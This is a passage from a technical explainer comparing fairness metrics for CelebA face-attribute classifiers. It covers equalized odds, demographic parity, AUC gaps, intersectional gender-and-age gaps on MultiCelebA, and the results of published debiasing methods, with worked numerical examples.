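To find out whether gender affects the answers, researchers compare women and men who share a target label. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of blond people whom the classifier labels blond. The true-positive-rate gap is

$$|\text{TPR}_w - \text{TPR}_m|$$

For the 98/82 classifier, the gender gap is 98 minus 82, or 16 points. The gap is the same on the balanced set and on CelebA's official test set, because changing the number of blond men does not change the share of them that the classifier recognises.

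Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro introduced the corresponding standard, called equal opportunity, in 2016. It requires groups to have the same true-positive rate, and some papers call the remaining difference DEO. *FairALM* (2020) uses this difference to search CelebA for biased tasks, with "Male" and "Young" as the protected attributes. It trains a model for five passes through the data, then keeps the target labels that the model predicts with at least 70% precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and a gap of at least four points.

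Equal opportunity makes most sense when the positive answer is a benefit, such as a loan. On most CelebA tasks, neither answer benefits anybody, so the choice of positive class is arbitrary, but it can change both the size of the gap and which gender does worse. With "smiling" as the positive class, the smile classifier of Zhang and colleagues has a gap of 25.3 points, and men do worse. The gap is 16.9 points, and women do worse, if the positive class is "not smiling".

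Equalized odds avoids the choice by requiring equality for both classes. The second condition usually concerns the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-blond people whom the classifier wrongly labels blond. For the 98/82 classifier, the false-positive rate is 18% for women and 2% for men, another 16-point difference. Papers combine the two differences in several ways, of which the mean is one:

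$$\text{equalized odds gap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|\text{TPR}_w - \text{TPR}_m| + |\text{FPR}_w - \text{FPR}_m|\Big)$$

Others take the larger of the two differences. The 98/82 classifier has a 16-point gap either way, but the smile classifier's gap is 21.1 points with the mean and 25.3 with the maximum. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses the mean and subtracts it from 100, so a higher score means a fairer classifier. On this scale, the 98/82 classifier scores 84.

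Another measure compares images that follow the training correlation with images that go against it:

$$\text{aligned minus conflicting} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{\text{blond women}} + a_{\text{non-blond men}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{\text{blond men}} + a_{\text{non-blond women}})$$

For the 98/82 classifier, the formula gives 98 minus 82, again 16 points. A large positive value suggests that the classifier has learned the correlation. The formula treats non-blond women, the ambiguous case on CelebA, as bias-conflicting. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) does the same. It describes a CelebA training set that has 89,754 images after every bias-conflicting image is removed, and the official training set contains exactly that many blond women and non-blond men combined.

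The same review tested whether bias measures respond to the kind of bias in the data. One series of experiments varied the size of the minority group in the training set, and another varied the number of images that broke the link between a facial attribute and gender. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each version without debiasing. As each kind of bias became weaker, the measures designed for it fell noticeably. This supports choosing a measure to suit the suspected cause of the bias.

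On a balanced test set, a little algebra shows why the accuracy gap can miss this kind of bias. There, the signed accuracy gap is half the difference between the signed TPR gap and the signed FPR gap, while aligned minus conflicting is half their sum:

$$A_w - A_m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta\text{TPR} - \Delta\text{FPR}), \qquad \text{aligned} - \text{conflicting} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta\text{TPR} + \Delta\text{FPR})$$

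Here Δ means the rate for women minus the rate for men. A classifier that uses gender as a cue for blond hair labels women blond more often, whether or not they are blond. This raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate for women. The first increase raises their accuracy and the second lowers it, so the two effects offset each other in the accuracy gap.

The same cancellation can occur in a score meant to measure equalized odds. In *Balancing the Scales*, Rizvi, Seth and Narang (2024) add up each group's accuracies on all the classes, then divide the lowest total by the highest. On CelebA's smiling task, they report scores of 99.1 for gender and 98.9 for age, where 100 is perfect. But the 98/82 classifier would score 100, because its accuracies add up to 180 for both women and men. The smile classifier of Zhang and colleagues would score 95.3 despite its 25-point gap on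 smiling people. Measuring equalized odds requires comparing the groups on each class before adding anything up.

### Comparing how often each gender gets an answer

Demographic parity ignores whether the answers are right. It requires the classifier to label the same share of women and men blond:

$$\text{demographic parity gap} = \big|P(\text{answer is blond} \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{answer is blond} \mid \text{man})\big|$$

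On the balanced test set, the 98/82 classifier labels 58% of women and 42% of men blond, a gap of 16 points. On the official test set, it labels 34.2% of women and 3.9% of men blond, a gap of 30.3 points. A perfect classifier would have a gap of 17.9 points there, because the shares of women and men who have the blond label differ by that much.

Demographic parity is therefore a poor target for hair colour, because a classifier could reach it on CelebA only by giving wrong answers. Paul and colleagues make the same objection, noting that a model that detects an age-related eye disease should find it more often in older people. The measure is easier to defend where the labels reflect a prejudice, as with "Attractive", because a classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would still have a demographic parity gap.

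Disparate impact, a ratio version of the gap, is the lower share of positive answers divided by the higher one. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) subtract this ratio from 1, so that zero means equality, and use 20% as the limit for a fair model, a threshold that has featured in a US legal case. On the official CelebA test set, the result is nearly the same for the 98/82 classifier (88.7%) and a perfect classifier (88.5%), although the difference in shares is 30.3 points for the 98/82 classifier and 17.9 for the perfect one.

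The table compares the main measures, in points except for the ratio. For the three right-hand columns, the images are CelebA's official test set.

| Measure | Question | 98/82 classifier, balanced set | 98/82 classifier | Always "non-blond" | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Are the answers right equally often for women and men? | 0 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 0 |
| Accuracy ratio | How large is the lower accuracy relative to the higher? | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
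| TPR gap | Does the classifier recognise blond women and blond men equally often? | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds gap | Are the error rates equal for women and men with the same hair label? | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned minus conflicting | Is accuracy higher on images that follow the training correlation? | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Demographic parity gap | Do women and men get the answer "blond" equally often? | 16 | 30.3 | 0 | 17.9 |

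The program that always answers "non-blond" is fairer than a perfect classifier under demographic parity and equally fair under equalized odds. It is less fair only under the accuracy gap and ratio. Since it gives everyone the same answer, its accuracy differs between groups only because the test set has a different proportion of blond people in each group.

### The decision threshold and the AUC gap

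All these measures use the classifier's yes-or-no answers, so they depend on the decision threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) uses the scores directly. For one gender, it is the probability that a randomly chosen blond person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-blond person of that gender:

$$\text{AUC}_w = P\big(\text{score}(\text{blond woman}) > \text{score}(\text{non-blond woman})\big)$$

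Tied scores count as half when computing AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC gap is the higher group's AUC minus the lower group's, and it measures how much better the scores separate the two classes for one gender than for the other. Changing the threshold or the share of blond people in a group doesn't change the gap's expected value.

An experiment published by Paul and colleagues in 2020 shows how much the accuracy gap and the AUC gap can differ. They trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA to tell young from old, with gender as the protected attribute, and left every older woman out of the training set to create a severe bias. Their test set had 1,000 images for each combination of age, gender and skin colour. The standard model classified 80.0% of men correctly but only 58.3% of women. If it was right on nearly all the young women, it was right on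 only about 17% of the older women.

They then kept the model and changed only the thresholds, choosing one for women and another for men so that the true-positive and false-positive rates would match:

| | Accuracy | Women | Men | Accuracy gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one threshold | 69.1% | 58.3% | 80.0% | 21.7 | 0.124 |
| Same model, separate thresholds | 70.0% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 0.7 | 0.124 |
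| TARA with filtering | 73.7% | 67.8% | 79.6% | 11.8 | 0.101 |

The accuracies for men in the table are the women's accuracy plus the published gap. With separate thresholds, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. The AUC gap stayed at 0.124, because the scores had not changed and still separated young from old less well among women than among men. To match women's error rates, the rule for men made more mistakes than necessary. Accuracy rose 11 points for women and fell about 10 for men, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

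Paul and colleagues chose the thresholds using a separate validation set that the other methods did not have. This set was balanced by age and gender and included the older women missing from the training set. They say this makes the comparison with their own method not entirely fair. Separate thresholds also require the system to know each person's gender when it is in use, which may be impossible or unlawful.

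TARA with filtering, the paper's own method, changes the model itself. It combines adversarial training with generated images of older women, but does not train the adversary on those images. It reduced the AUC gap to 0.101 and barely changed men's accuracy, but left an accuracy gap of 11.8 points. Separate thresholds therefore give a much smaller accuracy gap, while TARA gives a somewhat smaller AUC gap.

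The result was similar for skin colour, estimated from the pixels of each photograph. Separate thresholds reduced the accuracy gap from 13.9 to 1.0 points and again left the AUC gap unchanged, at 0.100. This time overall accuracy fell, from 74.4% to 73.2%.

An AUC gap of zero does not guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose a classifier ranks women and men equally well but gives every man a score 0.3 lower than a woman with the same hair. The AUC gap is zero, but with a shared threshold of 0.5 the classifier would miss a much larger share of blond men than of blond women. The accuracy gap and the equalized odds gap measure differences at the threshold in use, while the AUC gap reflects how well a developer could do by choosing a separate threshold for each group.

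The AUC for the whole test set can reveal such a shift in scores. In the age experiment, the standard model had an AUC of 0.772 for women and about 0.896 for men, but only 0.751 for everyone together. Unlike overall accuracy, overall AUC can be lower than the values for both groups, because it also compares people of different genders, such as a young man with an older woman. On a test set balanced by age and gender, half of all pairs are mixed in this way. The model must have ranked only about 67% of these mixed pairs correctly to get 0.751 overall, so its scores for women and men were evidently not on the same scale.

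### Measures that disagree on real classifiers

Qian and colleagues applied seven bias metrics to 22 debiasing methods on four datasets, including CelebA. They trained every model 16 times with the same data, settings and random seed, and used statistical tests to compare each method with its baseline. Of the 22 methods, 15 failed to reduce bias on all seven metrics.

On CelebA, one of their tasks was to predict "Attractive", with gender as the protected attribute. They tested FairALM and a simpler penalty on the squared gap. Both methods aim to equalise false-positive rates, and both succeeded. But both made bias amplification worse. For the hair task, bias amplification compares the share of women among the people whom the classifier labels blond with their share among the people who really have the label:

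$$\text{bias amplification} = \left|\frac{\text{women labelled blond by the classifier}}{\text{everyone labelled blond by the classifier}} - \frac{\text{blond women}}{\text{all blond people}}\right|$$

The hair task shows how one measure can improve while the other gets worse. Women are 93.2% of the blond people in the official test set. The 98/82 classifier labels about 4,190 women and 300 men blond, so women are 93.4% of its positive predictions. Bias amplification is only 0.1 points because the classifier's mistakes happen to be split between women and men in almost the same proportion as real blond hair.

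Now suppose a debiasing method makes the classifier recognise 80% of blond people and mislabel 5% of non-blond people as blond, whatever their gender. The equalized odds gap falls from 16 points to zero. But many of the false positives are now men, so women's share of the positive predictions drops to 82.6% and bias amplification rises to 10.6 points. The formula takes an absolute value, so a weaker link with gender counts as bias just as a stronger one does. Qian and colleagues average bias amplification over both labels, but it can still conflict with the equalized odds gap.

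The seven metrics also overlap. Three of them compare shares of positive answers: the demographic parity gap, its ratio version, and a version weighted by group size. With two genders and a fixed test set, the weighted version is a constant multiple of the demographic parity gap, about 0.47 on the official CelebA test set. Qian and colleagues also count the TPR gap and the FPR gap as two metrics, but when they average each over both labels of a two-class task, the results are identical, since a false positive for "blond" is a missed case of "non-blond". A method that improves five of the seven metrics on CelebA may therefore have improved only two distinct quantities.

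The results varied widely even between identical training runs, because parallel computation changes the order of rounding errors. With the simpler penalty, the demographic parity gap on "Attractive" ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 points over the 16 runs. On the smiling task, another debiasing method had a disparate impact of 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another, on either side of the 20% limit.

Tan and colleagues report a more extreme disagreement in tests on CelebA's wavy-hair label, with gender as the protected attribute. One model was a ResNet-18 with standard training on the task. The others were general image-and-text models, tested without any training for it. BLIP-2 and CLIP chose between captions describing wavy and non-wavy hair, while the other general models answered a yes-or-no question. A lower accuracy gap is fairer, but for the other two fairness measures Tan and colleagues subtract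 the gap from 100, so higher is fairer.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds score | Demographic parity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.57% | 6.76 | 81.91 | 67.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.71% | 7.62 | 84.81 | 71.52 |
| CLIP | 74.07% | 15.97 | 83.72 | 81.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.04% | 4.47 | 92.76 | 74.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.76% | 4.70 | 92.69 | 91.71 |
| BLIP-2 | 47.38% | 18.09 | 97.24 | 95.90 |
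| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 44.83% | 20.75 | 97.41 | 91.92 |

The two least accurate models have the best equalized odds scores and the largest accuracy gaps. BLIP-2 misclassifies more than half of the photographs, yet its equalized odds score is 97.24, compared with 81.91 for standard training.

Giving the same answer for every image explains most of this. About 32% of CelebA images have the wavy-hair label, and 58% show women. Suppose that 45% of women and 14% of men have the label, which is consistent with the overall 32%. A classifier that always answers "wavy" would be right about everyone with the label and wrong about everyone else, regardless of gender, so it would score a perfect 100 on both equalized odds and demographic parity. But its accuracy would be 45% for women and 14% for men, a gap of 31 points.

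BLIP-2 is a milder case. Its accuracy is 36.8% for one gender and 54.9% for the other, and its overall accuracy of 47.4% fits only if men have the lower figure. With the same assumed shares, a model would nearly match these results if it answered "wavy" for 87% of wavy-haired people and 71% of everyone else, regardless of gender. It would be right on 55% of women and 37% of men, a gap of 18 points, with an overall accuracy of about 48%. Its equalized odds score would be 100 and its demographic parity score 95.

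Such a model predicts "wavy" for most images, with little regard to the hair. Its predictions also depend little on gender, which is all that a good equalized odds score requires. Fewer men than women have wavy hair, so the model is wrong more often for men, and this produces the accuracy gap. Tan and colleagues point out that a trivial classifier can satisfy demographic parity, and the same is true of equalized odds.

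Accuracy alone would not always be enough to identify such a classifier. A program that always answered "not wavy" would be right on about 68% of the images, almost as many as Qwen2.5-VL 72B, and would score 100 on both parity measures. In this case the accuracy gap would reveal the problem, because it would be about 31 points under the assumed shares, compared with 4.70 for Qwen2.5-VL.

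## Measuring gender and age together

A gender gap pools young and old people, and an age gap pools women and men, so both can be small even when a classifier does badly on some combinations of gender and age. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of young women and old men but only 75% of old women and young men, and the four groups are the same size in the test set. Its accuracy is then 85% for women, for men, for young people and for old people. Both gaps are zero, although the error rate for old women and young men is five times the rate for everyone else.

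Finding such failures requires splitting the test set by gender and age together. With a yes-or-no target label, this gives eight subgroups, and a third binary attribute gives 16. Each added binary attribute halves the size of each subgroup in a balanced test set, so 1,000 images leave 250 per subgroup with one protected attribute, 125 with two and about 62 with three.

### The MultiCelebA benchmark

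Most CelebA experiments build in or measure one spurious correlation. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*, created a version with two, called MultiCelebA. The target label is High_Cheekbones. From CelebA's training set they drew 66,952 images in which women and young people mostly have high cheekbones, and men and old people mostly do not:

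| Cell | High cheekbones | Low cheekbones | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 44,582 young women | 16,220 old men | 90.8% |
| GC | 2,200 old women | 800 young men | 4.5% |
| CG | 2,200 young men | 800 old women | 4.5% |
| CC | 110 old men | 40 young women | 0.2% |

The first letter of each cell stands for gender and the second for age. G (for "guiding") means the image follows the correlation, and C means it conflicts. Gender and age each follow the correlation in 95.3% of images. Only 150 images (0.22%) conflict on both.

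Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on GG images alone to check that a network would use these shortcuts. In those images, cheekbones, gender and age each predict the label perfectly, so the network could use any of them. It separated people by gender and by age better than by cheekbones.

Each cell contains both classes, and its published accuracy is the mean of the two class accuracies. A CC accuracy of 19% could therefore mean 19% for both old men with high cheekbones and young women with low ones, or 38% for one group and zero for the other. Each cell also contains both women and men, so the difference between gender-aligned and gender-conflicting cells is a version of the aligned-minus-conflicting measure. It measures how much the classifier relies on gender as a cue, not whether it is more accurate for women or for men. In the rest of this section, "gender gap" and "age gap" refer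 to these aligned-minus-conflicting differences.

### Three gaps from four accuracies

With standard training, the network had these accuracies:

| | Age aligned | Age conflicting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender aligned | 98.2% (GG) | 89.2% (GC) | 93.7% |
| Gender conflicting | 58.2% (CG) | 19.0% (CC) | 38.6% |
| Mean | 78.2% | 54.1% | |

Kim and colleagues judge gender bias by comparing the rows and age bias by comparing the columns, but they print no gaps. The subtraction is simple:

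$$\text{gender gap} = \frac{GG+GC}{2} - \frac{CG+CC}{2} = 93.7 - 38.6 = 55.1$$

$$\text{age gap} = \frac{GG+CG}{2} - \frac{GC+CC}{2} = 78.2 - 54.1 = 24.1$$

$$\text{joint gap} = GG - CC = 98.2 - 19.0 = 79.2$$

The gender gap and the age gap add up to the joint gap because GC and CG cancel when the two formulas are added, leaving GG − CC. This holds for any four accuracies, so it is not a finding about the network.

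A more informative comparison starts from GG and changes one attribute at a time. Accuracy falls by 9.0 points (98.2 to 89.2) when only age goes against its correlation, and by 40.0 points (98.2 to 58.2) when only gender does. These drops add up to 49.0 points, but accuracy falls by 79.2 points when both attributes go against their correlations. A conflicting gender lowers accuracy by 40.0 points when age is aligned and by 70.2 when it is not, and the gender gap of 55.1 is the mean of those two drops. Someone who tested only one attribute at a time, keeping the other aligned, would badly underestimate the failure on CC.

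Much of the extra loss in accuracy comes from the percentage scale, which stops at 100. In GG the odds of a right answer are about 55 to 1. A conflicting age divides those odds by 6.6, and a conflicting gender divides them by 39. If the two effects multiplied, accuracy on CC would be 17.4%, close to the actual 19.0%. So the network may have no special difficulty with the combination. When only one cue conflicts, the remaining evidence is often enough for a right answer, but when both conflict, it usually isn't.

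### The same gaps after debiasing

The next table shows the results of these formulas for five training methods. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a second, deliberately biased model and gives more weight to images on which this model does poorly. Multi-objective training is Kim and colleagues' own method.

| Training method | GG | GC | CG | CC | Gender gap | Age gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
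| Standard | 98.2% | 89.2% | 58.2% | 19.0% | 55.1 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| JTT | 76.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 51.9% | 10.0 | 14.2 | 24.2 |
| LfF | 79.8% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 71.5% | −0.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Group DRO | 81.2% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 74.6% | 5.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Multi-objective | 82.4% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 1.6 | −1.8 | −0.2 |

LfF has an age gap of 8.4 points, but it would look perfect in a paper that reported only gender. Group DRO has almost no age gap but a gender gap of 5.6 points.

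For multi-objective training, the gender gap is 83.75 − 82.15 = 1.6 points. The age gap is 82.05 − 83.85 = −1.8 points, so the classifier does slightly better on images that go against the age correlation. The single drops from GG are 0.7 points for gender and −2.7 for age. Their sum of −2.0 again differs from the joint drop of −0.2, though by far less than before. The joint drop is nearly zero partly because the single drops have opposite signs. The four accuracies still differ by up to 3.4 points.

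The method treats each cell as one group and minimises a weighted sum of the four group losses. It adjusts the weights during training towards a point where no small change to the network would lower all four losses at once. In practice this raises the weight on CC, because the network quickly memorises those 150 images and the method gives more weight to groups with low training loss. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, and Kim and colleagues found that its weights on the two CC subgroups fell during training.

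The gain came with a drop in accuracy on GG, from 98.2% to 82.4%, and in accuracy weighted by the training mix, from 97.0% to 84.3%. The comparison also somewhat favours the debiasing methods, because Kim and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose settings and stopping points for every method except standard training. A much simpler method, which scales each image's loss by the inverse of its subgroup's size, came close on CC, at 78.7%, with both gaps under one point.

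Kim and colleagues then split the test images further without retraining any model. They first added Mouth_Slightly_Open as a third attribute, and then Smiling as a fourth. The table gives accuracy on the images that go against every correlation considered:

| Training method | Gender and age | Plus open mouth | Plus smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.0% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| Group DRO | 74.6% | 61.4% | 29.6% |
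| Multi-objective | 82.6% | 70.0% | 43.1% |

A network with almost no gender or age gap is still wrong more than half the time on the last group. A smile lifts the cheeks, so a classifier that uses smiling to judge cheekbones may not be making a mistake in the usual sense. The same applies, less strongly, to an open mouth. But the results show that a small joint gap for gender and age is little evidence of how a classifier uses cues left out of the calculation. Kim and colleagues stopped at four attributes because a suitable fifth was hard to find and would often have left some test groups empty.

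### Published formulas for the two gaps

Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, print columns headed "gender gap" and "age gap". They sampled 8,000 training images from CelebA, with both gender and age following the correlation 95% of the time, and a balanced test set of 1,000 images, 125 for each of the eight subgroups. Their gender gap is

$$\text{gender gap} = \frac{|GG - CG| + |GC - CC|}{2}$$

in the notation used above. The age gap follows the same pattern, with |GG − GC| and |CG − CC|. A further column gives the mean of the two gaps.

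For standard training on MultiCelebA, this formula also gives 55.1 and 24.1. The two formulas give different results only when a gap changes direction between the two halves of the data. If gender-aligned images had a ten-point advantage among age-aligned images and a ten-point disadvantage among the rest, subtracting the row means would give zero, while Hu and colleagues' formula would give ten. Their formula is better at detecting failures at an intersection, but it doesn't show the direction of the gap.

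Their own method, Echoes, also trains a deliberately biased model. After each pass through the data, it halves the weight of images this model misclassifies, so that the model keeps learning mostly the shortcuts. The main model uses the inverse of those weights. The table gives means over three runs.

| Target and method | Mean over groups | Worst group | Gender gap | Age gap | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
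| Smiling, standard | 76.0% | 36.0% | 41.0 | 11.1 | 26.1 |
| Smiling, Echoes | 69.5% | 58.7% | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Narrow eyes, standard | 60.6% | 13.1% | 62.7 | 19.4 | 41.1 |
| Narrow eyes, Echoes | 62.1% | 48.3% | 7.9 | 15.7 | 11.8 |
| Arched eyebrows, standard | 61.9% | 9.6% | 63.5 | 19.9 | 41.7 |
| Arched eyebrows, Echoes | 58.0% | 35.5% | 7.5 | 21.7 | 14.6 |

With standard training, the gender gap is more than three times the age gap on all three tasks, even though both attributes predict the label equally well in training. Gender is probably easier to see than age in a face photograph. The strength of an attribute's correlation with the label in the training data therefore doesn't determine the size of its gap.

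Group DRO hardly helped in these experiments. On smiling, it had a gender gap of 40.6 points and a worst-group accuracy of 37.9%. The likely cause is memorisation, because Hu and colleagues trained every model for 100 passes over the data and used the last version. Memorisation also made Group DRO ineffective in Sagawa and colleagues' first attempt at classifying blond hair.

Another set of formulas comes from UrbanCars, a dataset that Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by pasting a car onto a background and placing a second object beside it. The classifier must distinguish "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and so does the object (such as a stop sign or a cow). Both cues match in 90.25% of the images, exactly one matches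 in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. These shares are almost the same as in MultiCelebA, but here the researchers know exactly which cues they put in.

Li and colleagues measure each gap from in-distribution accuracy, which weights the groups by their shares of the training set:

- The background gap is the drop to images where only the background is uncommon for the type of car.
- The co-occurring-object gap is the drop to images where only the object is uncommon.
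- The joint gap is the drop to images where both are uncommon.

Papers often print these drops as negative numbers. Applying the same definitions to standard training on MultiCelebA, where in-distribution accuracy is 97.0%, gives a gender gap of 38.8 points, an age gap of 7.8 and a joint gap of 78.0. Compared with the results under Hu and colleagues' formula, the joint gap barely changes, but the gender gap is 16 points lower and the age gap is a third as large, because Li and colleagues' single gaps leave out the images where both cues are misleading.

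Measuring from in-distribution accuracy also lets a method improve its gap by getting worse on common images. Kim and colleagues tested several methods on UrbanCars:

| Training method | In-distribution | Both cues uncommon | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 28.4% | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 75.2% | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | 71.1% | 64.8% | 6.3 |
| Multi-objective | 91.8% | 87.6% | 4.2 |

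Subsampling has a much smaller joint gap than Group DRO, but it is about ten points less accurate on images where both cues are uncommon and 20 points less accurate in distribution. It would rank second by joint gap alone.

### Reducing one cue can strengthen another

Li and colleagues introduced a separate gap for each cue because worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the images where both cues are uncommon, so it cannot show which cue a classifier still uses. Using these gaps, they found that methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on another. They named this problem after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They also found it on ImageNet, where the cues were background, texture and a watermark.

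On UrbanCars, Hu and colleagues report that BPA, the clustering method of Seo, Lee and Han, cut the background gap from 48.9 to 32.3 points but widened the object gap from 23.7 to 29.7. The mean gap still fell from 36.3 to 31.0 points and worst-group accuracy rose from 19.2% to 21.6%, so neither summary figure shows that the object gap widened.

The effect also appears on faces, though it is smaller. On the arched eyebrows task, LfF, JTT and BPA each narrowed the gender gap by four to seven points but widened the age gap by two to three. A fourth method, DebiAN, narrowed both gaps on the same task, so the effect is not inevitable. Echoes removed most of the gender gap and left the age gap at 21.7 points, compared with 19.9 for standard training. That rise is within the variation between runs, but there is no sign of improvement.

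Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a mathematical account of why this happens. In the simplified model, each image has one core feature, which really defines the label, and several misleading cues. Each has a strength *s*. "Covering" a cue means training on images in which an editing program has randomised it, so that the classifier learns to ignore it. For any group of images whose core feature is intact, the classifier's decision depends on a single sum:

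$$\text{margin} = s_{\text{core}} \;+ \sum_{\text{uncovered, aligned}} s_j \;- \sum_{\text{uncovered, conflicting}} s_j$$

The classifier is right if the margin is above zero. In this example, cheekbones have a strength of 2, gender 3 and age 1.5. These values are invented, but they make gender a stronger cue than age, as in the experiments.

| Cell | Nothing covered | Age covered | Gender covered |
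|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 6.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| GC | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| CG | 0.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 |
| CC | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

At first the classifier is wrong only on CC. Training that removes the age cue makes it wrong on CG as well, because those images have a misleading gender cue that the age cue had been just strong enough to offset. By Li and colleagues' definition, this correction for age has opened up the gender gap.

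If gender is covered instead, the classifier gets all four cells right, although it still uses age. Alavi proves that, in general, not every cue has to be covered, as long as the core feature outweighs all the uncovered cues together. In the model, covering another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy. The lowest margin in the table rises from −2.5 to −1.0 even when covering age makes CG worse. A paper that reports only the worst group can therefore show steady progress while results for another group get worse.

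Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds with two added cues, a land or water background and a watermark. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with standard training. Covering the background raised it to 93.4%, but accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but accuracy on images with only a misleading background fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Covering both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

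In a harder test, a network had to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues. Alavi measured how each group changed whenever training covered one more cue. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. The one prediction that failed was that further covering would not affect groups whose conflicting cues were all covered already. These groups lost 8.5 points on average. The animal was often hard to recognise in these small pictures, and the network had been using the remaining cues to get some answers right.

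The additive rule fits MultiCelebA fairly well, because the effects of gender and age on the odds nearly multiply, which means they nearly add on a logarithmic scale. The theory predicts the strength of each cue less well. In one version, strength depends only on how often the cue matches the label. Gender and age match the label equally often in MultiCelebA, so a network should rely on them equally, but with standard training it relied far more on gender. In Alavi's other version, which is for training data without exceptions, strength depends on how prominent the cue is in the features. This is closer to what happens with faces, although MultiCelebA contains exceptions.

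### A 2026 result on smiling

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds edited photographs to the training set. A vision-language model first lists the visible attributes of each picture. For each class, the system then picks the attributes that are most informative about the label. An image editor changes one of these attributes or the target itself, for example by turning a young woman into a young man, and the classifier trains on both the original and edited images.

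The main experiments use one bias at a time, but an appendix reports a test on CelebA with two. The target is smiling, which is associated in the training set with being female and young. The system identified "female" and "young" as the cues for smiling, and "male" and "middle-aged" as the cues for not smiling.

| Training method | In-distribution | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.62% | 46.90% |
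| SoftCon | 96.89% | 51.75% |
| DFA | 79.56% | 53.75% |
| LfF | 62.15% | 51.08% |
| BiasEdit | 96.53% | 63.41% |

SoftCon trains the network to place images of the same class close together in feature space, and DFA swaps features between images to create new combinations. BiasEdit reaches a worst-group accuracy of 63.41%, which is 16.5 points above standard training and 9.7 points above DFA, the best of the seven other debiasing methods compared. This is still not far above the 50% that guessing would give. BiasEdit's in-distribution accuracy barely drops, whereas DFA's drops by 17 points.

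The two columns don't show the source of the remaining errors. The paper doesn't report a gender gap or an age gap, and it doesn't name the worst group. BiasEdit could have removed the age cue and left much of the gender cue, or the reverse, and produced the same two figures.

The test set is also hard to trace. Seo, Park and colleagues write that they follow the protocol of *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier debiasing method that ranks training images by how easily a network learns them, on the assumption that the easiest contain the most misleading cues. They give neither the number of test images nor error bars. Hu and colleagues used the same target and two attributes, but these results cannot come from their test set. With 125 images in a group, accuracy changes in steps of 0.8 points, or 0.27 when averaged over three runs, and no such average equals 46.90%.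 Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 36.0% in Hu and colleagues' version, so BiasEdit's 63.41% and Echoes's 58.7% do not show which method is better.

### Combining the two gaps

Authors who want one figure for both attributes can average the gaps, add them, take the larger one, or report the worst intersection.

The mean of the gender and age gaps can fall sharply even when only one of them improves. On arched eyebrows, Echoes cut the mean gap from 41.7 to 14.6 points, but the age gap did not improve. Because gender gaps start out much larger, a method can do well on the mean by reducing the gender gap alone.

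Adding the gender and age gaps ranks methods in the same order as averaging them, because the sum is twice the mean, but the sum is easier to interpret. If the gaps are the absolute differences between the two row means and between the two column means, their sum equals the larger of two absolute differences in accuracy, GG versus CC or GC versus CG. For multi-objective training on MultiCelebA, the gaps of 1.6 and 1.8 add up to 3.4 percentage points, which is the difference between GC at 85.1% and CG at 81.7%. Keeping the signs would give the joint gap of −0.2, which does not show that difference.

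The larger gap better suits a developer who wants to limit the bias on each attribute. It gives 21.7 for Echoes on arched eyebrows, which draws attention to age. But it treats gaps of 20 and 20 points the same as gaps of 20 and zero.

None of these figures determines the accuracy at the worst intersection. Three invented classifiers illustrate why:

| | GG | GC | CG | CC | Mean accuracy | Gender gap | Age gap | Joint gap | Worst cell |
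|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 95% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 75% |
| Classifier 2 | 90% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 70% |
| Classifier 3 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 65% | 80% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 65% |

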